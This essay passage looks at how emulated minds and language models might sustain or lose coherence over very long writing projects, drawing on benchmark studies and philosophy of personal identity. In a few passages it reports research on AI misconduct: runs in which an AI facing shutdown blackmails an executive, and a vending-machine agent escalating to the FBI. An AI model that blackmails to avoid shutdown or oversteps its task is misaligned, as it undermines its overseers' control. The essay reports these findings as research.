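Nobody has data on minds this old. The oldest people have lived a little over 120 years, and their brains decayed physically while they accumulated experience. An emulation does not have to simulate the decay. If decay is what makes old people inflexible, an emulation might stay adaptable for far longer than Hanson expects.

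Age could change a novelist's interests before it harmed her ability. Hanson expects older emulations to prefer peace to excitement, and to be calmer, more trusting and less neurotic than younger ones. After fifty books, a thriller writer might no longer want to write about people in danger.

Loneliness could set in earlier. If a human friend visits every Sunday, an emulation at k = 1000 waits 19 subjective years between visits, so it finishes the series before the second one. It could slow down to human speed for the conversation, but it would still spend the years between visits without the friend.

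Hanson's emulations avoid this by living among others that run at the same speed. Employers usually copy whole teams, and in the larger labour markets the members of a team mostly socialize with one another and retire at the same time. A publisher could likewise run an editor and a few friends alongside the novelist. Each companion would add to hardware costs, and after ten years the novelist might still know only a handful of people well enough to write about.

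### Short-lived copies and saved states

An emulation can also get work done without ageing. Hanson describes "spurs", copies that an emulation makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire by the close of the day. He expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation society, often on tasks that take a subjective hour. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the original learns nothing from what they do.

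Suppose the novelist makes one spur each morning, and the spur writes that day's share of the series. A million words over ten years is about 270 words a day. If the original wakes for a minute to read the new page before making the next spur, each spur starts out remembering the whole story so far. Over the ten years, the original spends about 61 hours reading, so it ages less than three days.

The writing is likely to suffer, though, because each spur knows the finished pages but not the abandoned drafts or the reasons for abandoning them. A spur working on the tenth novel would have read the first nine but written none of them, while an author who had written all nine might have become much better at it. The original could reduce this loss by having each spur leave notes, but later spurs would then have more to read.

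Whether this is a kind way to write a book depends on what ending means to a copy. Hanson expects emulations to see a copy's end as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Someone who considers each end a death would count 3,650 deaths in writing the series.

Operators could also restart a writer from an earlier point. Hanson thinks emulations could save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or about a million copies in ten subjective years. If the novelist has grown bored with her heroine by the eighth book, the operator can restore the copy saved at the end of the fifth, when she still liked the character. The restored novelist remembers nothing of books six and seven, so she can read them almost as a stranger would, which may help her find their faults.

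Restarting does not remove the cause of the boredom. With the same inputs and the same random numbers, the restored novelist would get bored on the same page. Different random numbers would change the details, but she might well tire of the heroine at about the same time. The operator has to change something else, perhaps by giving her a different book to write first or a note from her later self about what went wrong.

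### A person who reflects for a very long time

Some ideas in AI safety depend on a mind whose judgement stays sound for much longer than a series takes to write. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal for an AI precisely without listing what is good. Bostrom calls this approach "indirect normativity". Designers describe a process for working out the goal and use whatever goal it produces. In Christiano's version, a simulated person thinks for a very long time in a virtual environment and then decides what the AI should value.

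Speed has no role in this proposal because the simulation is a mathematical definition that nobody has to run. The AI only has to reason about what the person would conclude.

The length of the reflection still matters, because the conclusion depends on what the person has become by the end. Someone who had become as repetitive as Vinge's tape loop would give whatever answer they had been repeating. Companions in the simulation could prevent loneliness, but the group might develop social pressures and end up with values that its members would have rejected at the start. An AI that followed the definition would pursue those values anyway.

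Christiano presented his proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

A novelist who spends a thousand years on one book faces a milder form of the problem. By the time she chooses among the drafts, she is a thousand years older than when she had the idea, and her younger self might have preferred a different draft. Restarting from a saved state would restore her earlier taste, but she would lose everything she had learned since.

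### Drift in language models

A language model's rule f stays the same, so the model does not age in the way Hanson describes. But the text it continues from grows, and that alone can change how it behaves.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. The models stayed close to that character in long conversations about programming, but drifted from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. A conversation's subject therefore seems to matter as well as its length. A model narrating a novel in the voice of a desperate man might drift sooner than one writing a manual of the same length, though the study did not test novels.

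Long tasks can also go wrong without any emotional conversation. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business over a long period, ordering stock and setting prices. The best models made money in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had failed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up. They often began with a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived, which the model then built on.

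Newer models are much steadier. In a second version of the test, which covers a simulated year, the best models of late 2025 increased their starting money roughly tenfold. However, the manager of a business gets corrections that a novelist does not. If a delivery never comes, the manager eventually finds the machine empty, but a novelist who gives a character the wrong age gets no such signal from the manuscript.

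### Counting contradictions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how often models contradict themselves in long stories. They wrote 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, searched each story for passages that contradicted each other and quoted both as evidence. The errors included impossible dates, characters who forgot what they knew, and people whose names or looks changed.

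GPT-5 had the lowest rate of contradictions, at 0.113 per 10,000 words, or about one every 88,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305 per 10,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, while two of the weakest models had more than three. If these rates held over a series of ten 100,000-word novels, GPT-5's series would contain about 11 contradictions and Claude Sonnet 4.5's would contain 52.

The true numbers are probably higher, because the checker found only 55% of the 1,000 errors that the researchers planted in 200 stories. Of the errors it reported, 88% were real. If it performs equally well on errors that models make themselves, the series would contain about 18 contradictions for GPT-5 and 84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

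Two professional web novelists searched the same 200 stories and found only 17% of the planted errors. But they finished within two days and earned a dollar per story. Unless the stories were much shorter than usual for the benchmark, the novelists cannot have read them all closely. The result suggests that quick readers miss most contradictions, but it doesn't suggest that devoted fans of a series would miss them too.

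Some contradictions are deliberate. A narrator might say her brother is dead and then meet him at a railway station in the last chapter. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not separate planned surprises from mistakes.

The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story, as it would if the writing stayed equally reliable throughout. A writer that makes one error every 20,000 words makes five in a 100,000-word novel and fifty in a series of ten such novels. If the writing were getting worse, errors per 10,000 words would rise with length.

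There is reason to expect contradictions to become more frequent as a series grows, because each involves two facts and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of facts. If each novel establishes 500 facts, one novel contains about 125,000 pairs and a ten-novel series contains about 12.5 million. If every pair had the same small chance of clashing, the series would have about a hundred times as many contradictions as one novel.

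Linear growth in contradictions therefore suggests that most pairs of facts never have an opportunity to conflict. Facts about a minor character's kitchen seldom matter once the story leaves it. But a series keeps returning to its main characters, and its later books depend on facts from its earlier ones, so contradictions might grow faster across ten novels than within 10,000 words. On the most pessimistic assumption, GPT-5's series would contain more than 1,000 detectable contradictions instead of 11.

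The distance between contradictory passages also matters. In *Lost in Stories*, contradictions about geography came on average 31% of a story's length after the original fact, and contradictions about dates nearly 30%, while confusions about who was narrating came less than 5% later. That 31% would be about 3,100 words in a 10,000-word story, but three novels in a million-word series. While writing the seventh book, a writer might need to recall the layout of a house it last described in the fourth.

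### Whether later pages get worse

The original benchmark requested a story length but did not enforce it. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 of the same prompts but required at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words. If longer stories were harder to keep consistent, error density should have risen with each increase in length.

It did not do so reliably. The table shows the contradictions per 10,000 words for three models, first writing alone and then with ConWriter, a consistency system the researchers built around them.

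| Model | Alone: 3,000 words | Alone: 6,000 | Alone: 12,000 | With system: 3,000 | With system: 6,000 | With system: 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

When GPT-5 wrote alone, its error density was 0.31 at 3,000 words and 0.20 at 12,000. These figures are based on very few mistakes. Qwen3.5-Plus made one detected error in its 20 shortest stories and about eight in its 20 longest, so one more error at the shortest length would have doubled its density there. The study shows no sign of a steep rise in density up to 12,000 words, but it is too small to rule out a gradual one.

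Consistency is only one part of quality. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade stories on aspects such as pacing, character and voice, with deductions for faults such as predictable plots and too much explanation. The prompts came from published short stories, so the researchers could also grade a human story of the same length for each prompt.

| Writer | 1,000–4,000 words | 4,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 | Share of requested length written, longest stories |
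|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 68.1 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 52.7 | 109% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 8.7 | −11.8 | 88% |

Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell as the stories grew longer, while the human authors' scores did not, so a grader bias against long stories is unlikely to explain the decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score up partly by stopping early. The size of the decline depends on the grading scheme. Under a second scheme, Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 74.8 to 70.4. A model did all the grading, and model judges have disagreed badly with human readers about fiction before.

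A story can get weaker as it gets longer, even if it contains no more contradictions per page. The plot may drag in the middle, or a character may stop making her own choices, without creating any inconsistency.

Some models fail more visibly. LongWriter-Zero-32B, an open model trained to write at great length, ran on and repeated itself heavily. Repetition tends to lead to more repetition, because the model continues from text that includes every phrase it has already repeated. The resulting text is closer to a literal tape loop than anything Vinge's human-like mind would produce.

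Other models stop too soon. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked older models for documents of up to 500 chapters, and all fell far short. When asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. This weakness has shrunk quickly. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words when *Lost in Stories* asked for 8,000 to 10,000.

The best evidence from whole books concerns a much smaller model. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on about 6,000 public-domain books. The model writes a plan for the book and then, for each later chapter, a more detailed plan followed by the text. The researchers scored how well each chapter followed its own plan. The score was 73.1% for the first chapter, 65.4% for the second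 and 50.8% for the last.

Part of the early drop comes from the procedure, because the model plans and writes the first chapter directly from the plan for the book, before it plans the other chapters. The decline after the second chapter is harder to attribute to the procedure, although it was uneven and at least one earlier chapter scored as low as 37.2%.

The researchers converted marks on a seven-point scale to percentages, with one as 0% and seven as 100%, so a score of 50.8% does not mean that half of the planned events took place. The average mark was about 4.9 for the second chapter and about 4.0 for the last.

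A chapter can depart from its plan without contradicting any earlier page, so plan-following can decline while error density stays level. Human novelists often abandon their outlines because they have thought of something better. But Zierstek and colleagues treat the decline as a failure and consider their model's plan-following too weak for reliable book-length writing, because planned material goes missing. In a series, that material might be a clue the next book depends on.

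The study compared its own model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only on first chapters, so it does not show whether those two would also lose track of their plans. The other measurements stop at GPT-5.4 and models of about the same age. Error density has fallen so much between generations that the rates for older models are better treated as upper limits for the newest ones. None of these tests required anything near a million words, so they do not show whether the newest models can keep a text of that length coherent.

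### Outlines, records and fresh starts

Writers have long used outlines to control sprawling plots. An outline is short enough to reread before every chapter, and it lets an author find a problem with the ending before writing the beginning. But some of the outline gets lost when the author turns it into prose.

Zierstek and colleagues measured this loss at each stage. For original fiction, their model's short preview of the book scored 93.7% for following the user's request. The full plan scored 54.2% for following the preview, and the first chapter scored 39.2% for following the plan. For fan fiction, where the model also had to respect existing characters and events, the plan scored 28.1% and the first chapter 31.1%. Much of the request was therefore lost before the book's length could have any effect.

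An outline can make a capable model less consistent. *ConWriter* also tested DOME, an earlier system that combines a changing outline with a memory of the story. At 3,000 words, DOME raised Qwen3.5-Plus's error density from 0.17 to 0.85 but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 1.07 to 0.70. The paper suggests that loosely controlled plans help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

Their own system keeps a record of the story's facts and checks every scene against it. One part holds what should stay fixed, such as the rules of the world and the style of narration. Another lists events, relationships and unanswered questions, and changes as the story goes on.

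Suppose the next scene takes the narrator to her dead brother's flat. Before the model writes it, the system lists what must already be true (she has the key), what the scene must change (she finds his letters) and what must not happen (a neighbour mentions seeing him last week). The model writes a draft, and the system checks it against the list. If the draft includes the neighbour's remark, the model rewrites only the sentences at fault. The system adds new facts to the record only after the scene passes, so that later scenes do not build on a mistake.

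The system also gives extra attention to sentences that the model seemed unsure about. *Lost in Stories* offers some support for this. In two open models, passages containing errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning the models spread probability more widely over possible next tokens.

As the earlier table shows, the record and checks at least halved the error density wherever the model had made any errors. Removing the changing part of the record raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's density at 3,000 words from 0.13 to 0.75. The stories also became almost twice as long, so the comparison does not isolate the record's effect.

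The checks use many tokens. On five longer stories, the system used about three times as many tokens as Qwen3.5-Plus alone, eight times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thirteen times as many as GPT-5.4-nano. A fast writer has time for these checks, but more checking does not always help. When the system sent GPT-5 many corrections, the model sometimes ignored them or made them but missed the required length. At 6,000 and 12,000 words, it could not reliably finish.

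A record can also be too strict. If it lists the brother as dead, a check will reject the scene at the railway station unless someone has told the system about the surprise. A model that updates the record after every scene could also introduce copying errors, like those in the documents in the study by Laban and colleagues. Keeping the old versions would let the writer trace a wrong entry back to the scene where it first appeared.

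Restarting is easier for a language model than for an emulation, because the text is most of the model's state. An operator can delete a bad chapter and have the model write it again from the end of the previous one. This removes a recent mistake, but not any habit that began earlier. If the model has ended every scene since the second chapter with someone looking out of a window, it will probably do so again.

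The operator can instead open a new session with only the outline, the record and the last few pages. The old habits then have much less influence, and the model no longer has to find one relevant sentence among a million words. But it also loses every detail missing from that material. The record may include a note that the narrator misses her brother, but probably not that in the first novel she laid two plates for supper and put one back. The model could not then return to that moment in the tenth novel.

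## How copies of one writer come to differ

Suppose the operator opens two new sessions and gives both the same outline, record and last few pages. The two sessions would write the same tenth novel unless their random numbers, rounding or later inputs differed.

### From one random number to two texts

Fresh random numbers are usually enough to make copies of a language model write different things. In the earlier example, one fork might write "The ferry was empty" and the other "The ferry was late". Each fork then calculates the probabilities for its next word from a different text, so one might go on to explain why the ferry was empty while the other describes the wait. Even if both forks drew identical random numbers from then on, they would apply them to different probabilities.

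The model gave "late", "empty" and "gone" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that both forks produce the same word is therefore 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they differ at this word 62% of the time. Most words are easier to predict. When the model gives one token a probability of 99.5%, two forks differ about 1% of the time.

If two forks had a 1% chance of differing at each token, the chance that they still matched after n tokens would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 tokens and 0.7% after 500, or little more than a page. To have an even chance of writing the same 130,000-token novel, their chance of differing at each token could be no more than about 1 in 190,000. The real chance varies from word to word, and fiction has many words as open as the one after "The ferry was", so forks would probably diverge within a few sentences.

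Emulations can diverge even without random numbers, because they receive different sensory inputs. If one of two identical copies of a novelist gets a phone call, their states differ from the moment the phone rings.

### When a different word makes a different story

Two forks can use different words throughout and still tell the same story. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for words that change what the rest of the text says. A story will probably go differently if Billy wakes up in a spaceship rather than a hotel, but most of the likely word choices at a given point should make little difference.

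The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a text, then went back through it token by token. At each point, they tried the other tokens that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. In the story task, the model had to finish with one of two set endings, which made the outcomes easy to count.

Only 7% of the 30 stories contained a point at which the odds of the two endings changed abruptly. But small chances added up over the course of a story, and on average the model had a 73% chance of drawing at least one word that would shift the odds by roughly 40 percentage points or more.

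GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and it wrote these stories without planning them first. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a language model that writes "hole" instead of "hotel" by accident might change the story to fit, which a person usually would not do. They add that a model with hidden reasoning could behave differently, since it can plan the story before writing it.

Experiments on reasoning also suggest that plans matter more than the sentences around them. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which an AI learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs the AI decides to blackmail the executive. The researchers removed a single sentence from the AI's reasoning, had it continue from that point, and repeated this until the sentence's idea stopped coming back. Sentences about the AI's own survival disappeared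 after one to four attempts, and losing them hardly changed the decision. Key planning sentences were harder to remove, and losing them had a larger effect.

How much the copies differ therefore depends on when the operator makes the fork. If the writer already has an outline in which the narrator meets her dead brother at a railway station, both copies will probably write that scene, in different words. If the fork comes before the outline, one copy may bring the brother back and the other may leave him dead, and every later chapter will depend on that choice.

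### Judgements that split

Forks can also come to different conclusions about the same facts. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this most directly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They first asked whether it makes sense to say that a model has beliefs. They put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. They had to answer some questions with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

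For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the other answers well. It put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder treat that number as the model's degree of belief.

They then tested whether the belief belongs to the model or to the instance. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per field, without having to commit to a number. They then drew five separate probability judgements from each line, which gave 25 judgements per case and 750 per model in each field.

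About half of the variation within a case depended on which line of reasoning the instance had followed. The other half was between answers that continued the same line of reasoning. Those answers could still differ because the prompt asked for some further reasoning before each one.

Suppose the 25 judgements of one case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the line of reasoning accounts for half the variance. Two judgements from the same line then typically differ by 10 points, and two from different lines by 14. But the line of reasoning could also account for half the variance if every judgement fell between 61% and 63%, so the share alone doesn't show how far apart the forks are.

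In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 lines of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They used an instance's probability judgements to predict its decisions, and vice versa. Answers from a different line of reasoning also helped with these predictions, which suggests that instances of one model tend to hold similar beliefs. Answers from the same line generally predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin.

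A publisher who asked one fork whether the hints about the brother were clear enough would therefore learn something about the other fork's opinion, but would still need to ask the other fork to be safe. The branching experiments did not include GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, so it is still unclear whether forks of stronger models agree more.

A modest difference in belief can flip a yes-or-no decision. Macar and colleagues repeatedly gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same résumé and had it decide whether to interview the candidate. On eight prompts with mixed results, it answered yes 46.3% of the time on average. Allowing for the spread between prompts, two instances would disagree in about 45% of cases, close to the maximum of 50%. However, the researchers had picked this model and these prompts because the answers varied.

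They also found which sentences tended to shift the decision. For example, when the model wrote that the candidate was overqualified, it became more likely to answer no. Two forks can therefore disagree about the same résumé because they happened to consider different things. Two forks rereading the same chapter might also disagree if one happened to consider its pace and the other its dialogue.

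Some influences are harder to spot. The researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, and gave the opening of that reasoning to an instance that had never seen the hint. The longer the opening, the more often the instance chose the hinted answer, and the effect usually built up gradually. A fork that had read one harsh review might likewise keep writing cautiously after the review was gone from its text, because the cautious pages it had already written would still be there.

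Letting copies read each other's reasoning may not remove these differences. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, inserting a sentence of doubt from another run of the same model hardly changed the decision. Doubts the model produced itself at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects.

### A narrow range of stories

Studies of language models suggest that a thousand forks would tend to write similar kinds of book, even though forks diverge easily.

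Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and had it continue the story 100 times. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending, in which the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. In 50 of them the policeman said to take the second left, in 18 he said to take the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

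These figures explain how the forks can use different words but tell similar stories. There are countless ways to write a policeman's directions, and the random numbers determine which one each fork writes, so two forks will rarely produce the same sentence. But the model gives about half of its total probability to versions in which the narrator takes the second left, so two forks will both send him that way about a quarter of the time.

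A copy that departs from the usual story can even return to it. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. By default, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. An opening that made the nurse male led to more same-sex couples. But sometimes, even after an opening about a nurse and "his partner", the model changed the plot so that the nurse turned out to be a woman.

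The same names and places also keep turning up. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small recent models, using prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. More than half of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

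The researchers extracted 71 names, 247 words for places and 345 for professions, enough for about six million combinations. Yet two stories picked at random would both contain a lighthouse about a quarter of the time. The prompts gave the models almost no detail, though, and a detailed outline would presumably remove most of the lighthouses.

It would not necessarily get rid of the familiar plots. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that popular Chinese models wrote novels with very similar plots, in which a hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) describes work by Russell and colleagues, who found that AI stories explain their themes too much and tend to have tidy, single-strand plots.

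Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared whole narratives in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from an online writing forum, and short stories people posted in response, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. An automated judge then compared one story with two others and picked the one closer to it in plot and theme. Its choices matched those of human judges 82% of the time.

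For most of the larger models, the judge chose the candidate from the same model as the first story 80% to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the first story, the judge chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because it compares two stories by one model with stories by two different people. Two stories by the same person might be much more alike, and so might two by forks of one emulated novelist.

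### How much of the sameness is real

Any two answers to the same question have something in common, so researchers can easily overestimate how alike the answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), the best-known study of how similar models' answers are, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored every pair for similarity of meaning, with 1 for the closest match. The average score exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, so a publisher could not count on variety from using several models.

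Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity score for pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but the shared request accounts for a good part of the score. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

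Studies also disagree about how wide a range of ideas models produce. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 other models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%, and the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

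Most of the rarer metaphors appeared only in answers that listed several. The river's share rose to 85.1% among answers that offered just one. The models can evidently come up with other metaphors, but a fork that has to choose one will probably choose the river.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made such short answers more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel had less success with whole stories. Telling the models what to avoid added little variety, as did raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely.

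Extra computing can add some variety. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write one story piece by piece, producing 100 versions of each piece and keeping the one whose events were least predictable. This took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model as writing the story once. The result was more unusual and, in the researchers' view, more interesting, though it still scored below a human story from the same prompt. A fast AI with a distant deadline would have time for this method, but speed alone would only produce similar stories sooner.

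### Copied teams

The studies of sameness concern language models that start each story afresh, whereas emulations that live apart form different memories and have different companions. Hanson expects newly copied teams to create distinct cultures quickly. He also expects the moment of copying to matter to an emulation's sense of identity, but is unsure whether copies lose their shared identity gradually or all at once.

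Suppose a publisher copies a team of a novelist, an editor and two friends. In one copy, the editor makes a joke about a sentimental ending, the others repeat it, and soon nobody dares to write one. The other team never hears the joke. Within a few subjective months, the two novelists could disagree about what is embarrassing, even though nobody has changed their mind about literature in general.

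Hanson suggests that copies of one original could collect statistics on how they have fared and use these to advise each other on what to do next. He expects distinct team cultures to make such advice less useful. For example, knowing that other copies of the novelist did well with short chapters may not help a copy whose editor hates short chapters.

Other pressures would keep copies alike. Hanson thinks employers will want workers whose productivity varies little but will prefer variety among trainees, presumably because they can copy the best one. He also expects working relationships to stay similar across copies, so that other pairs can use what one pair learns, while friends will prefer to keep their friendships distinctive. Nobody has copied a team, so these are predictions from economics and social science.

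A forked novelist might also try to write differently from her copy. This is hard because both start with the same idea of what would be different. If each decides to avoid the obvious ending, they may both choose the same unusual one. The publisher could prevent this by asking one for a tragedy and the other for a comedy.

### A week apart at high speed

At higher speed, two forks take more steps before anyone compares them, though the chance that they differ at a given step stays the same. At k = 1000, forks that are compared once a week each go through about 19 subjective years between comparisons. Forks of a language model that produces 750 tokens per second could each write about 450 million tokens in a week, or some 3,500 novels.

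How much further apart this drives them depends on how divergence grows. A simple assumption is

divergence = c × Tᵃ,

where T is the subjective time since the last meeting, c sets the scale and a sets the rate of growth. If a = 1, forks that have been apart twice as long differ twice as much. If a = ½, the difference grows like the distance between two people who each wander at random, since some of their steps cancel out. The table compares forks that meet once a week with forks that do so at human speed.

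| k | Subjective time between weekly meetings | Divergence if a = 1 | Divergence if a = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 1,000 times | 32 times |

Both values of a are guesses, and divergence may not follow this formula. The hint experiment, in which a bias built up sentence by sentence, gives some reason to expect divergence to grow steadily, at least over short reasoning. The stories in which the nurse became a woman again suggest a limit, because copies of a model that keeps returning to its usual plots can diverge only so far. For emulations, a shared temperament might set a similar limit, while separate team cultures could raise it.

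Nobody appears to have measured how quickly the differences between copies grow over a long period. Smolin and Wilder examined the effect of a single short bout of reasoning. The Kafka experiment compared finished continuations, not forks at successive stages. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 repeated plot events more often when the continuations shared a longer opening, but that shows the effect of a longer common past rather than a longer time apart.

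An experimenter could measure how copies diverge by making 20 copies of a model after it writes the first novel of a series and having each continue the series separately. After every chapter, each copy would answer the same questions about matters the first novel left open, such as whether the brother had meant to leave. Similar questions about unrelated books would show whether the copies' general taste was also changing, or only their plans for this series.

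Forks running at the same speed can meet without slowing down. At k = 1000, a meeting held once a week in subjective time happens about every ten minutes of clock time.

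## What to make of copies that disagree

Suppose a publisher forks an emulated novelist when she finishes the third book of a ten-book series. The forks, Iris and Nora, each spend a subjective month planning the remaining books, which takes 43 minutes at k = 1000. When they meet, Iris wants the hero to die in the last book and Nora wants him to live. The publisher might see them as one undecided author or as two authors who disagree.

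### One author or two

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) made famous a thought experiment in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so the man would survive if only one half were transplanted. Parfit asks how he could then fail to survive when both transplants succeed. But the man can't be just one of the two people, because nothing favours one over the other. Saying that he is both is odd too, because a duel between the two would then involve three people, one on each side and one on both.

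Parfit proposes that the man survives as two different people without being identical to either. The two share a past self but are not the same self. On this view, Iris and Nora are two authors, and the woman who wrote the first three books is a past self of both.

A brief division may still leave one person. Parfit imagines that he can disconnect the halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he tries a different calculation with each half, then reunites them and writes up the better result. He counts this as one person with a divided mind, because there is one body and the halves soon reunite. Iris and Nora have no way to reunite, but after only a month they still share nearly all their memories and plans.

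It may not matter which description the publisher chooses. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit compares such cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later under the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this learns nothing more by asking whether it is really the same club. The philosopher David Lewis held instead that two people exist from the start and share everything until they divide, so even the first three books would have two authors. Lewis wanted to hold that identity and mental continuity both matter in survival, but Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that nobody can consistently hold both views.

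If Iris and Nora are language models, we can't count them by their bodies. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether it has a real mind. Iris and Nora have had separate threads since the fork, so they would now be two such entities. Congdon, in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), complains that this account deals mostly with the mechanics and leaves out experience.

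*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) considers several ways to count minds in language models. If a mind is the model running on one conversation, Iris and Nora are two minds. But a mind could also be the machinery that produces one stable character wherever the model is running. Iris and Nora would then be two branches of one mind that believes both that the hero should die and that he should live. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this much stranger than a person changing her beliefs over time, because in both cases different experiences explain the conflicting beliefs. They think the bigger problem is that no memories pass between the branches.

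The choice also affects what happens when a publisher moves Nora to a newer, faster model. The internal states a language model stores as it writes can include plans. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. The same model on another server can rebuild nearly the same states by rereading the text, but a different model forms its own and may produce a different rhyme. So if Nora planned to save the hero but never wrote that down, the new model might not save him. Chalmers would say the conversation continues with the same entity, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind has taken over.

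Even forks with the same text can behave differently if their stored states differ. In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they shifted the stored states from its earlier replies towards its usual assistant character, without changing the text, it called itself a language model all ten times.

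The number of authors may determine who signs the contract, but it doesn't determine how much weight either opinion deserves, because two people can make the same mistake and one person can catch her own when she looks again the next day.

### What Aumann's theorem requires

Part of the dispute is factual. Iris thinks most readers would finish the series even if they heard that the hero dies, and Nora thinks most would give up. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people cannot hold different probabilities for the same claim if they started with the same probabilities (a common prior), updated them on their evidence by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

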